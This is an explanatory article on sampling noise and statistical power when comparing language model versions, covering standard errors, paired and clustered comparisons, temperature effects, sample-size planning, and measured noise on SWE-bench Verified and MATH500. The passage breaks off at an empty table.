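# Statistical power and sampling noise in comparing language model versions

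## Why two scores can differ when nothing has changed

To find out whether a new version of a language model is better than the old one, testers put questions to both and compare the scores. Sampling noise is the part of the error in each score that comes from chance, such as which questions were chosen or how the model happened to answer them on that try. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. A reader who sees 72% for the old version and 74% for the new one needs a rough idea of both the noise and the power before concluding whether the new version is better.

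### Versions, items and scores

A model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training. A version is one fixed set of weights, but the name a customer types can later refer to a different version. Google Cloud's *How to use model version aliases* describes an alias as a label that its owner can move from one version to another. The model built into Apple's devices changes with operating system updates, and in Apple's *For Model Control & Metadata*, an exchange with developers, an engineer confirms that an app cannot stay on an older version. Results also depend on the system prompt, a set of hidden instructions that many services put before the user's words. *Dating the Model* (2026) traces some of the variation in test results to the current date, which software inserts into those instructions, so a score can change overnight even when the weights stay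 the same.

A benchmark is a test made up of a list of items. An item may be a multiple-choice question, a math problem or, for an agent (a model that uses tools over many steps), a bug to fix in a program. In one run, the model answers each item once, and a grader marks the answers. The grader may be a program that compares the answers with a key, a second language model that applies written criteria, or a person. Right answers usually count as 1 and wrong answers as 0, and the score is the average, so 70 right answers out of 100 give a score of 70%.

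An average score hides how uncertain the result on each item is. A model may succeed 90% of the time on one task and 50% on another, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. The same model can pass an item in one run and fail it in the next because text generation involves chance. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The model then continues from that token, so one early draw can lead to a different line of reasoning and a different final answer.

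A setting called temperature controls how widely the draw ranges. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, but on ordinary servers the answers can still vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that a Qwen model, given the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Servers process many users' requests together in batches whose size depends on traffic, and the batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order gives a slightly different sum, which is sometimes enough to make another token the most probable. When the researchers rewrote the arithmetic so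 that batch size no longer affected the result, all 1,000 responses were identical.

### Five sources of variation

An unchanged model's score can vary for five main reasons. Question noise comes from the choice of questions, since another hundred on the same subject would be a little easier or harder for the model. Answer noise comes from the model answering the same question differently from one run to the next. Rewording the prompt can turn a right answer into a wrong one even when the meaning stays the same. The hardware running the model affects how its calculations are rounded and, for agents, how much memory and time each task gets. The grader may also mark the same answer differently on a second reading.

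Question noise and answer noise raise the scores on some items and lower them on others, so a longer test averages them out. A change of prompt, hardware or grader can shift the scores on most items in the same direction, and a longer test doesn't remove that shift.

*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of wording by comparing pairs of answers from one small model, Qwen-3 8B, on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Two answers to the same question differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was identical and 17.2% of the time when it was different.

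*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the type of processor, the number of processors and the batch size all alter responses, most of all in models that reason at length before answering. Hardware can also affect scores through something much cruder than rounding, the computing resources available to each task. For Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, engineers ran one Claude model through Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of technical command-line tasks, and varied only those resources. The model scored 6 points higher with the most resources than with the least.

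Graders make both random and consistent errors. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had AI judges grade identical answers ten times at temperature 0. The main judge reversed 4.9% of its verdicts on the Arena-Hard test, and the rate across four judges ranged from 0.13% to 9.7%. The main judge's reversals largely cancelled out, and no model's overall result against the baseline switched between a win and a loss. A grader that is consistently harsher or more lenient distorts comparisons more. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), upgrading an AI essay grader to a newer version from the same family shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that when a judge is too generous to one system, only adding judges reduces the error; adding test items does not. The prompt, hardware and grader therefore have to stay the same across both versions for the statistics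 to be useful.

### One unchanged model, two sets of 100 items

Suppose a model's true success rate is 70%, meaning it would correctly answer 70% of all the questions of a certain kind that anyone might ask. A tester draws 100 such questions at random and scores the model, then draws another 100 and scores it again. The first score is 74% and the second is 66%.

The standard error is the typical distance between a score and the truth. For items marked right or wrong, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives it as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the success rate and n is the number of items. Here it is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 points. Because both scores have this error, the standard error of the difference between them is √(4.6² + 4.6²), or about 6.5 points. Chance errors of this kind closely follow a bell curve, in which 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard errors of the middle,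 so gaps of up to about 13 points are unremarkable. By chance alone, a gap of at least 5 points in either direction occurs nearly half the time, and a gap of at least 10 points about one time in seven.

The tester does not know the true rate and has to estimate the true difference from an apparent drop of 8 points. A 95% confidence interval is the observed difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, and over many repetitions 95% of such intervals contain the true difference. Here the interval runs from a gain of 5 points to a loss of 21. It includes zero, so the data are compatible with no change, and equally compatible with a loss of 16 points.

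A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if nothing had changed. It is not the probability that the two versions are the same, though people often misread it that way. For the 8-point drop it is about 0.2, well above the 0.05 below which researchers by convention call a result statistically significant. In Anthropic's hardware experiment, the gap between the tightest setup and one with three times the resources had a p-value of 0.40, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 40% of the time. The 6-point gap between the tightest setup and the unlimited one had a p-value below 0.01. Chance is a poor explanation for that second gap, but a small p-value does not identify the cause, and in this experiment the model was the same throughout.

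A false alarm occurs when a tester concludes that a version changed when it did not. With a threshold of 0.05, this happens in 5% of comparisons between unchanged models, or once in twenty on average, which matters for release reports that list dozens of tests. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing models, corrected for the number of tests in a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant.

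The opposite error is missing a real change. Suppose the true rate had fallen from 70% to 65%. A comparison of two sets of 100 items would find a significant difference only about 12% of the time. This probability is the test's power against a 5-point drop. The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true difference that a test detects with a chosen power, usually 80%. Here it is roughly 18 points. It has to exceed the 13 points needed for significance, because a true difference of exactly 13 points would produce an observed gap above 13 only half the time. *Ask Which, Not How Good* sets its minimum detectable difference at 1.96 standard errors, so a test would miss a true difference of that size about half the time.

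Halving the standard error takes four times as many items. With 3,000 items behind each score, the 13 points in the example shrink to 2.3, so a 2-point gap is still within the noise. Testing both versions on the same items usually narrows the range further, because items that are hard for one version tend to be hard for the other. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, advise against relying on the bell curve for tests with fewer than a few hundred items, because the error bars understate the uncertainty. This understatement is slight at 100 items and a success rate near 70%, but it grows as tests get shorter and as scores approach 0% or 100%.

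### When the items are a sample, and when they are not

All of this arithmetic assumes that the items were drawn at random from a much larger population of possible items. Miller calls this population hypothetical, infinite and unseen; Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of the same work, calls it a "question universe". Hardly any test is made this way, since its makers write or collect whatever items they can. The assumption is still useful because people who read scores seldom care about these hundred questions in particular, and want to know about skill at arithmetic or programming and whether the result would hold on a new test of the same difficulty. The arithmetic needs adjusting when items come in clusters, such as five questions about one passage, which carry less information than five unrelated ones.

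For some purposes, it is wrong to treat the tasks as a sample from a larger pool. A company may keep a suite of tasks that its product has to perform, many of them taken from past failures. Anthropic calls such suites regression evals and expects a pass rate close to 100%. If a new version can no longer process a refund that the old one handled, that failure matters even though another draw of tasks might have left the refund out. Because only these exact items matter, question noise drops out of the calculation and leaves only answer noise. The tester can then reduce the error as far as the budget allows by running the same items repeatedly.

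Reusing the same questions can remove all of the variation between a model's scores or none of it. Suppose two models both have a true rate of 70%. The first always gets the same 70% of questions right and always fails the rest, while the second has a 70% chance on every question. If each model is tested on two fresh sets of 100 questions, the difference between its two scores has a standard error of 6.5 points. If each is tested twice on the same 100 questions, the first model repeats its score exactly, while the second model's scores vary as much as before.

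Some scores barely change when a model is run again, while others move by several points. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic-centred models, reports running each model three times on every test, changing only the random seed. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than a point, but on one test of 100 questions the standard deviation between runs averaged 3.1 points. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) found that coding agents' scores can also differ by several points between runs on the same tasks. A single run can't show how much a model's score varies.

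*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of items, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all similar items. The usual standard error suits generalized accuracy but is too large for benchmark accuracy. According to NIST's announcement of the work, *New Report*, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. Both findings can be correct, so a tester has to choose beforehand which kind of accuracy the decision depends on.

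### Three questions about a new version

People who ask whether a model "got worse" may mean any of three things, and evidence about one can be useless for answering another.

When testing whether a model has changed at all, a difference in either direction counts. An average score can hide these changes because gains on some items cancel losses on others. When Faghih and colleagues switched on the mode in which Qwen3 models reason before answering, accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell by only 3.0 points on average. Yet across rewordings, 25% of the questions became more likely to be answered correctly and 32% became less likely.

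The tester has to decide how large a change matters, preferably before seeing the scores. On a very large test, a difference of 0.3 points can have a tiny p-value though no user would notice it. On a small test, the lack of a significant result proves very little, because the confidence interval can be as wide as a gain of 5 points to a loss of 21. To show that a version has not changed materially, the tester needs a confidence interval that lies wholly inside the range of harmless differences.

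Calling a model version worse, rather than just different, requires a judgement about what counts as good, and the grader may have got that judgement wrong. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 used a loophole in the airline's policy to find a better solution for the customer than the test's makers had foreseen. The grader marked it as a failure. The same model at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, where the grader rejected "96.12" because the listed answer was "96.124991…". The score was 95% after researchers fixed the grading and the tasks and gave the model a less restrictive software setup. An error bar around the 42% would not have revealed these problems, since error bars cover only chance.

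## The standard formulas, worked on two invented models

Miller explains the standard methods through two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought, which a company is considering for programming and mathematical work. Both are scored on three real tests. MATH has 5,000 competition problems, HumanEval has 164 short Python programming tasks, and MGSM has 250 grade-school word problems, each in ten languages, for a total of 2,500 items. Galleon scores 65.5% on MATH and Dreadnought 63.0%. Dreadnought leads on the other two, with 86.7% against 83.6% on HumanEval and 78.0% against 75.3% on MGSM.

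Dreadnought wins two of the three tests, and by slightly wider margins, but the scores are a much weaker reason to choose it once their errors are known. The calculation is the same when the two models are an old and a new version of one product.

### The error in a single score

The general formula for the standard error of an average score is

SE = √(Var(s)/n), where Var(s) = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²/(n − 1)

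Here sᵢ is the score on item i, s̄ is the average score and n is the number of items. To get the variance, which measures how widely the item scores spread, the tester subtracts the average from each score, squares the results, adds them up and divides by n − 1. Dividing the variance by n and taking the square root gives the standard error. When every item scores either 0 or 1, the variance is practically equal to s̄(1 − s̄), so the formula becomes the yes/no version from the earlier example, √(s̄(1 − s̄)/n).

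For Galleon on MATH, this is √(0.655 × 0.345/5,000), or 0.67 points. Dreadnought's error is 0.68 points. On MGSM the two errors are 0.86 and 0.83 points. HumanEval is about thirty times shorter than MATH, and its errors are much larger, at 2.9 points for Galleon and 2.7 for Dreadnought. (Miller's table has 3.2 and 3.0, which do not fit the scores beside them.)

The yes/no formula gives too large a standard error on tests that award partial credit. Suppose a model earned half a point on every item. Its item scores would not vary, but the formula would return the same standard error as for a model that got half the items right. Miller found that Meta's report on its Llama 3 models made this mistake by applying the yes/no formula to every test.

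Many testing tools instead estimate the error by bootstrapping, which means redrawing items at random from the test many times and recording how much the average varies. Miller considers this unnecessary for a plain average over many items, where the formula estimates the same error in one step.

### The error in a difference

The simplest way to compare two scores is to combine their errors:

SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

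On MATH the standard error is 0.96 points, so the 95% confidence interval for Galleon's 2.5-point lead runs from 0.6 to 4.4. On HumanEval the standard error is 3.9 points, and the interval for Dreadnought's lead easily includes zero. On MGSM the standard error is 1.2 points, and the interval for Dreadnought's 2.7-point lead runs from 0.4 to 5.0. By this calculation, Galleon's lead on MATH and Dreadnought's lead on MGSM are statistically significant.

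This unpaired formula is right when the scores come from separate reports, or when the testers drew different random subsets of the items. If both models answered the same items, it ignores how their scores vary together. Some problems on MATH are hard for nearly any model, and a test that happens to contain many of them lowers both scores. The unpaired formula treats that shared drop as if it could create a difference between the two models.

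A paired comparison removes it by subtracting item by item. For each item the tester calculates dᵢ, Galleon's score minus Dreadnought's. The value is 1 if only Galleon solved the item, −1 if only Dreadnought did, and 0 if they tied. The error of the average difference is then

SE_paired = √(Var(d)/n)

Miller gives the two models' item scores on MATH a correlation of 0.50, where 0 means their successes are unrelated and 1 means they solve exactly the same problems. Given the two models' overall scores, this implies that Galleon alone solved about 638 problems, Dreadnought alone solved about 513, and both solved or both missed the remaining 3,849. Accounting for the correlation reduces the standard error of Galleon's 125-problem lead from 0.96 to 0.68 points and narrows the interval to between 1.2 and 3.8 points.

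A reader who has the two errors and the correlation r, but not the item scores, can get the same result from

SE_paired = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

If the two standard errors are about equal, pairing cuts the variance of the difference by a fraction equal to the correlation r. A correlation of 0.5 halves the variance, the same reduction as doubling the number of items. Anthropic found correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 when it compared leading models on popular tests, so pairing usually reduces the standard error by between a sixth and almost a half, without requiring extra answers.

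Pairing doesn't always change whether a difference is significant. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering 14 subjects. Pairing reduced the typical error of a difference from about 1.6 points to 1.3. Before any correction for the number of comparisons, five of the fifteen differences between models were significant with pairing, and five were significant without it.

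For HumanEval, Miller assumes a correlation of 0.64, which gives a paired error of about 2.4 points. The interval runs from a 7.7-point lead for Dreadnought to a 1.5-point lead for Galleon. Miller prints an error of 2.1 points and a slightly narrower interval, which also includes zero. For MGSM, the correlation is 0.37 and the paired error is about 0.95 points. The evidence for Dreadnought's lead now looks stronger, with an interval from 0.8 to 4.6 points and a p-value below 0.01, but MGSM violates an assumption behind every formula so far.

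### Items that come in groups

The formulas treat the items as independent draws. But MGSM's 2,500 items are 250 problems, each in ten languages, and a model that gets a problem wrong in English is likely to get it wrong in German too. The ten versions of each problem form a cluster, like several questions about one passage or several bugs from one program.

The clustered standard error, which Miller takes from the social sciences, adds a term for this similarity:

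SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

The sum covers every pair of different items within the same cluster, counting each pair in both orders. Suppose the average score is 75%. Two right answers in one cluster contribute 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.06. Two wrong answers contribute 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56, and one of each contributes about −0.19. If the results within a cluster were unrelated, the positive and negative products would cancel on average and leave the ordinary standard error. If a model tends to get a whole cluster right or a whole cluster wrong, the positive products outweigh the negative ones and the standard error grows. If all the items in a cluster always share one result, each cluster counts as a single item.

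Miller measured the effect of clustering on real tests with Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the naive standard error was 0.44, a ratio of 3.05. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM and only 1.10 on RACE-H, a reading test with 3,498 questions about 1,045 passages.

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so squaring these ratios gives the factor by which clustering reduces the effective number of questions. DROP's 9,622 questions gave about as much information as 1,030 unrelated ones, MGSM's 2,500 about as much as 710, and RACE-H's 3,498 about as much as 2,890. DROP has about sixteen questions per passage and RACE-H has three to four, which partly explains the difference between them. Miller concludes that Meta's intervals for reading tests in the Llama 3 report were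 probably too narrow because the calculation didn't account for questions sharing a passage.

To compare two models on a clustered test, the tester puts the differences dᵢ into the clustered formula in place of the scores. The ratio from the single scores may not hold for the differences, because subtraction cancels a passage's effect when it is equally hard for both models but not when it suits only one of them.

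For Galleon and Dreadnought on MGSM, the paired and clustered standard error is 1.7 points. The interval now runs from a 6.1-point lead for Dreadnought to a 0.7-point lead for Galleon, so the difference is no longer significant. The table gives each interval as Galleon's score minus Dreadnought's, in points.

| Test | Difference | Unpaired | Paired | Paired and clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | +2.5 | +0.6 to +4.4 | +1.2 to +3.8 | no clusters |
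| HumanEval | −3.1 | −10.8 to +4.6 | −7.7 to +1.5 | no clusters |
| MGSM | −2.7 | −5.0 to −0.4 | −4.6 to −0.8 | −6.1 to +0.7 |

Only Galleon's lead on MATH remains statistically significant. Miller writes that a careful analyst would therefore lean towards Galleon, the opposite of the first impression, but this slightly overstates the evidence. The HumanEval and MGSM results do not show that the models are equal, since their confidence intervals still lie mostly on Dreadnought's side. A company that needs a programming assistant also learns very little from a 2.5-point lead in competition mathematics.

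Software now handles most of this. *Scoring Metrics*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains that the institute's testing framework, Inspect, calculates clustered standard errors once the tester names the grouping. Inspect's default interval also adjusts for the number of clusters. With 14 clusters, it extends 2.16 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96, because so few clusters give only a rough estimate of the standard error.

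### What repeated answers can and cannot reduce

All the errors so far combine question noise and answer noise. To separate them, Miller writes the score on an item as

sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ

where xᵢ is the average score the model would get if it answered item i infinitely often, and εᵢ is the luck of one particular answer. If σᵢ² is the variance of that luck on item i, the variance of the whole test score is

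Var(s̄) = (Var(x) + average of σᵢ²)/n

Var(x) is the question noise and the average of σᵢ² is the answer noise. Two tests with the same score can have very different proportions of each. NIST found that a group of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. One task asks about small tables of data and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, the models answered each question more consistently across tries, but their success varied more between questions.

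If the model answers every item K times and the tester averages the scores on each item, the answer noise falls to σᵢ²/K and the question noise does not change.

Miller works this out for a test on which the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The question noise is then 1/12 and the answer noise 1/6, for a total of 1/4. Answering each question twice halves the answer noise, which cuts the total by a third. Four answers per question cut the total by half, and six cut it by five ninths. More repeats can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the question noise of 1/12 remains.

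Testers often mistakenly treat every answer as a separate item. In Miller's example, with 198 items and ten answers to each, a tester who entered all 1,980 right-or-wrong scores into the simple formula would get a standard error of 1.1 points. The correct figure is 2.2 points, because the ten answers to one item also form a cluster. Inspect avoids this mistake by averaging the answers to each item before it calculates the standard error.

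Answer noise can be eliminated on some tests. If the model answers a multiple-choice question with a single token, the tester can use the probability it gives to the right letter as the score. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 scores 0.8 every time. This doesn't work when the model reasons before answering, because the probability of the final letter then depends on the reasoning, which varies from run to run.

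Repeated runs of the same task can add little information, as an experiment by Lamberti (2026) shows. In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost*, seven models corrected 36 flawed R scripts. They received the requested changes either as a plain list or as comments attached to the relevant lines. Each model attempted each task 13 times in each format, which gave 468 pairs of runs per model. The experiment compared instruction formats rather than model versions, but the statistical problem is the same.

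Lamberti measured the clustering with the intraclass correlation ρ, the share of the variance in the paired differences that lies between tasks rather than between repeats of one task. With m repeats per task, the design effect is

1 + (m − 1)ρ

The design effect is the factor by which clustering inflates the variance, so it corresponds to the square of Miller's ratios. DROP's ratio of 3.05, for example, amounts to a design effect of 9.3. Lamberti's design effects ranged from 2.4 to 12.4 across models and outcomes.

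The largest ρ was 0.95, for the correctness of Qwen3-coder. Its 468 pairs carried about as much information as 38 independent ones, barely more than the number of tasks. Compared with running each task once, the 13 repeats reduced the variance by less than 5%. For the much weaker Llama 3.1, whose ρ was 0.11, they reduced it by about 80%. Repeats did so little for some models because in 82% of the combinations of model, task and format, either every run succeeded or none did.

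Lamberti had planned the experiment as if the pairs were independent, and the first analysis also treated single runs as the unit. The final analysis averages the repeats and compares the formats across the 36 tasks. In that analysis, the smallest detectable difference in correctness ranged from about 3 to 21 points, depending on the model, and Lamberti notes that only more tasks would improve the power. Even 36 may overstate the number of independent tasks, since they come from shared templates and reuse much of the same code, so they are not fully independent either.

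### Why lowering the temperature does not help

Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to get rid of answer noise without paying for repeated answers, unless the tester wants to know how the model behaves at that temperature.

Suppose a model takes a true/false test, and its chance of answering correctly at temperature 1 is again spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the items. At temperature 0 the model always gives its more probable answer, so an item with a 60% chance of success is always answered correctly and an item with a 40% chance is always answered incorrectly. The average score stays at 50% and the answer noise disappears, but the question noise triples from 1/12 to 1/4 because each item's chance of success is now either 0 or 1.

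Temperature 0 doesn't help a tester who collects one answer per item, because the total variance is 1/4 at either temperature. At temperature 1, that total is 1/12 from the questions plus 1/6 from the answers. If the tester collects several answers per item, temperature 0 is worse, because every repeat returns the same answer, whereas repeats at temperature 1 can bring the variance down towards 1/12.

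In Miller's other example, the chances of success run evenly from 1/3 to 1, with an average of 2/3. At temperature 0, three quarters of the items become certain successes, and the score rises from 67% to 75% although the model is unchanged. Question noise grows about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16. The total variance of a single answer falls slightly in this case, from 2/9 to 3/16, so the score is more precise, but it measures performance at a setting that customers may never use.

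Temperature can also change how a real model works through a problem. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a version of Qwen3-32B compressed to about two bits per weight. The model scored 65.0% at temperature 0.6 and 60.6% at temperature 0. At temperature 0 it got stuck in loops in 28.8% of its answers, compared with 18.0% at 0.6, and its answers were longer on average.

*GYROval* (2026) notes that commercial services do not guarantee identical answers at temperature 0. Enforcing identical answers on one's own servers reduces throughput by roughly a third. Some newer models do not let users choose the temperature. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, ignores any value the user sets, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*.

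### How many items a comparison needs

A tester can use the same quantities to plan a comparison. The tester chooses δ, the smallest true difference worth detecting, and a power, here 80%.

An observed difference is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference is δ, the observed differences form a bell curve around δ, and 80% of them lie above the point 0.84 standard errors below δ. For 80% power, that point must be at the significance threshold, so δ must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero.

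The standard error of a paired comparison depends on three kinds of noise. Miller writes ω² for the question noise that remains after pairing, which is Var(x_A) + Var(x_B) − 2Cov(x_A, x_B). The covariance, Cov, is large when the two models find the same items hard. The answer noise of the two models is σ_A² and σ_B², divided by the number of answers each gives per item. This gives the minimum detectable difference:

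δ = 2.80 × √((ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/n)

Solving for n gives the sample-size formula:

n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/δ²

The 7.85 is 2.80 squared. A tester who wants 90% power instead of 80% replaces it with 10.5.

In Miller's first example, there is no answer noise, ω² is 1/9, and the difference to detect is 3 points. The formula gives 7.85 × (1/9)/0.03², or about 969 items, so Miller suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000. But Miller mistakenly derives the 1/9 from a correlation of 0.5 between the two models. That correlation gives an ω² of 1/12, for which 727 items are enough. An ω² of 1/9 requires a correlation of one third, which is near the bottom of the range that Anthropic measured, so 969 is a cautious but reasonable figure.

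Leaving out the answer noise matters much more. If each model answers every item once, with the answer noise of 1/6 from the earlier example, detecting a 3-point change takes about 3,900 items instead of 969. With ten answers per item, it takes about 1,260. A test of 1,000 items can detect a 3-point change only if the tester has removed nearly all the answer noise.

Miller's other example uses a fixed test of 198 items, the size of GPQA Diamond, a widely used set of graduate-level science questions. Here ω² is 1/9 and both models have an answer noise of 1/6. The minimum detectable difference is 13.2 points with one answer per item and 7.5 points with ten. (The formula gives 13.3 and 7.6 for exactly 198 items; Miller's figures fit 200.) Even an unlimited number of answers per item would only reduce the minimum detectable difference to 6.6 points.

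Ten answers to each of 198 items make 1,980 answers per model. If the tester could instead collect one answer to each of 1,980 different items, the minimum detectable difference would drop to 4.2 points. New items are better than repeated answers whenever they are available, because they reduce both kinds of noise. Repeats are useful when the test is fixed or when good new items cost more than extra answers.

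By the same formula, the HumanEval comparison's paired standard error of 2.4 points gives a minimum detectable difference of about 6.6 points. If Dreadnought really were 3.1 points better, a test of this size would show a significant difference only about a quarter of the time. Reaching 80% power would take roughly 750 tasks instead of 164. On MGSM, detecting a true difference of 2.7 points would take about 815 problems, each in ten languages. Adding more translations of the existing 250 might help little.

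The inputs must come from earlier data. A tester needs several answers from each model to each item to estimate the answer noise. For clustered tests, Miller provides versions of ω² and σ² that account for similarity within clusters, and recommends that any trial sample consist of whole clusters.

### Comparing many versions at once

Six versions of a model make fifteen pairs. Instead of treating each pair separately, Mandujano Reyes fits one equation to all the scores:

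score = overall average + version effect + item effect + remaining noise

This is a mixed-effects model. The version effects are fixed quantities that the tester wants to know. The item effects are random, so the method treats the items as draws from a larger population and estimates how much their difficulty varies. A clustered test adds a random effect for each passage or problem. With two versions and no clusters, the method gives the same result as Miller's paired comparison. With more versions, all of them contribute to the estimate of how hard each item is.

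NIST applied a related method to 22 leading models on three tests and often obtained narrower intervals than simple averages gave, but the extra precision depends on extra assumptions. The usual equation assumes that questions are equally similar within every cluster. If some passages have nearly identical questions and others have varied ones, the equation can give a different standard error from Miller's clustered formula, which works directly from the data.

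Leaving out a term can also inflate the error. Mandujano Reyes at first included an effect for each question's subject but not for the question itself, and got an error of 1.57 points for each difference, about the same as without pairing. Adding the question effect reduced it to 1.30.

The method can fail entirely on right-or-wrong scores. The usual equation for such scores did not work on Lamberti's data, because it has no finite solution for tasks on which every run succeeded or every run failed. Lamberti then used a simpler, linear equation and related checks, but 42 of the 89 linear fits were singular, meaning the software had set some of the variation between tasks to zero or treated two effects as perfectly correlated. A singular fit can hide real clustering, as happened in an early simulation by Mandujano Reyes. Lamberti based the conclusions on the 36 task averages instead.

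For small samples, *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Bayesian version of the method, which starts from stated assumptions about the likely values and updates them with the data. The estimate for each group of items also uses data from related groups, so results remain stable with fewer than 20 data points per test. With so little data, though, the starting assumptions can affect the answer considerably, so a tester should check whether other reasonable assumptions lead to the same conclusion.

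## SWE-bench Verified and MATH500: noise from questions and noise from answers

The sample-size formulas need values for question noise and answer noise, and Miller's examples used invented values. Wang (2025) measured both kinds of noise on real models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, using millions of graded answers from many tests.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems that people reported in open-source Python programs. The model has to change the program's code, and automated tests check the result. Wang used the public leaderboard, which holds one answer per task from each system. MATH500 has 500 problems from MATH, the competition test in Miller's example. Each model answered every problem about 1,000 times, enough to estimate its chance of success on each problem to within about 3 percentage points.

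In an all-pairs comparison, Wang calculated the paired standard error for every pair of models on each test and plotted it against accuracy. The comparison covered more than 100,000 pairs across all tests and settings. The plots omit pairs more than five standard errors apart, because it is clear which model is better.

### A rule of thumb for the error

On most tests, the paired standard error turned out to depend on little besides the accuracy p and the number of items N:

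SE(A − B) ≈ √(p(1 − p)/N)

The right-hand side is the standard error of one score. An unpaired comparison of two equally accurate models has a standard error √2 times as large, so the rule implies a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' item scores. This is the middle of the range Anthropic found.

With this rule, a reader can judge a published gap without seeing the results on individual items. For the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with one answer per task, it gives these figures in points:

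| Accuracy | Standard error of the difference | Gap needed for significance | Minimum detectable difference (80% power) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.2 | 4.4 | 6.3 |
| 80% | 1.8 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 95% | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.7 |

If an old version solves 80% of the tasks and a new one solves 82%, the gap is 10 tasks, but it would have to be about 18 to be statistically significant.

Wang explains the rule with a simple model in which both models have the same chance u of solving a given item and answer independently. The probability that only one of them succeeds is 2u(1 − u), which is zero when u is 0 or 1 and one half when u is 0.5. Wang assumes that u follows a beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, which concentrates u near 0 and 1. The average of 2u(1 − u) is then p(1 − p). At 80% accuracy, two equally good models would disagree on 16% of the items, or 80 of the 500 tasks. The success rates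 that Wang measured fit the beta shape well, apart from some items that every model fails.

The rule has exceptions. When models score near chance on a multiple-choice exam such as MMLU, the noise is closer to the unpaired figure, because two models' lucky guesses are unrelated. The six small models that Mandujano Reyes compared on MMLU-Pro also had a larger paired error than the rule implies, about 1.3 points instead of 1.1. On SWE-bench Verified, two results from SWE-Fixer did not follow the rule because the system filtered existing answers by a fixed rule instead of having the model answer again.

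Near the top of the scale, the gap needed for significance shrinks, but so does the room for improvement. In an online exchange with gwd, SWE-bench co-creator ofirpress called the Verified test saturated at 93.9%. At that level, the gap needed for significance is 2.1 points, about a third of the 6.1 points left to gain. Some of those points may also be out of reach because of faults in the test. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the test "Flawed", and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a related test, are broken. A task that rejects correct solutions gives both versions a zero, so it can't reveal an improvement.

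### How much of the noise comes from the answers

Wang also found that answer noise is usually larger than question noise in a paired difference. For pairs of finished models on MATH500, the standard error from the questions was typically less than half the standard error from the answers. Because variances add, the questions then contribute less than a fifth of the total variance.

In a single score, however, question noise can be larger than answer noise. The paper's companion website, *Measuring all the noises of LLM evals* (2026), gives figures for 150 checkpoints, which are snapshots of models saved during training. On SWE-bench Verified, the typical error of one checkpoint's score is 2.2 points. Question noise alone would give 1.8, so it makes up about two thirds of the variance. The paired difference between two checkpoints has an error of 1.9 points, but question noise alone would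 give only 0.22, or about 1% of the variance. The same tasks are hard for both checkpoints, so subtracting one score from the other cancels nearly all of the question noise, but not the random variation in their separate sets of answers. The pattern is similar on SWE-bench Pro, where the total paired error is 1.5 points and question noise alone would give 0.25.

Repeated answers are therefore very useful for comparing closely related models, such as two checkpoints from the same training run. Ten answers per task from each checkpoint would cut the paired error on SWE-bench Verified from 1.9 points to about 0.6, and the gap needed for significance from 3.7 points to 1.2. But this benefit isn't guaranteed, since repeated answers added almost nothing for one of the models in Lamberti's experiment.

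Wang uses HumanEval, with its 164 programming tasks, to show how pairing and averaging work together. These are the figures for two models that each solve about half of the tasks, in points:

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Gap needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
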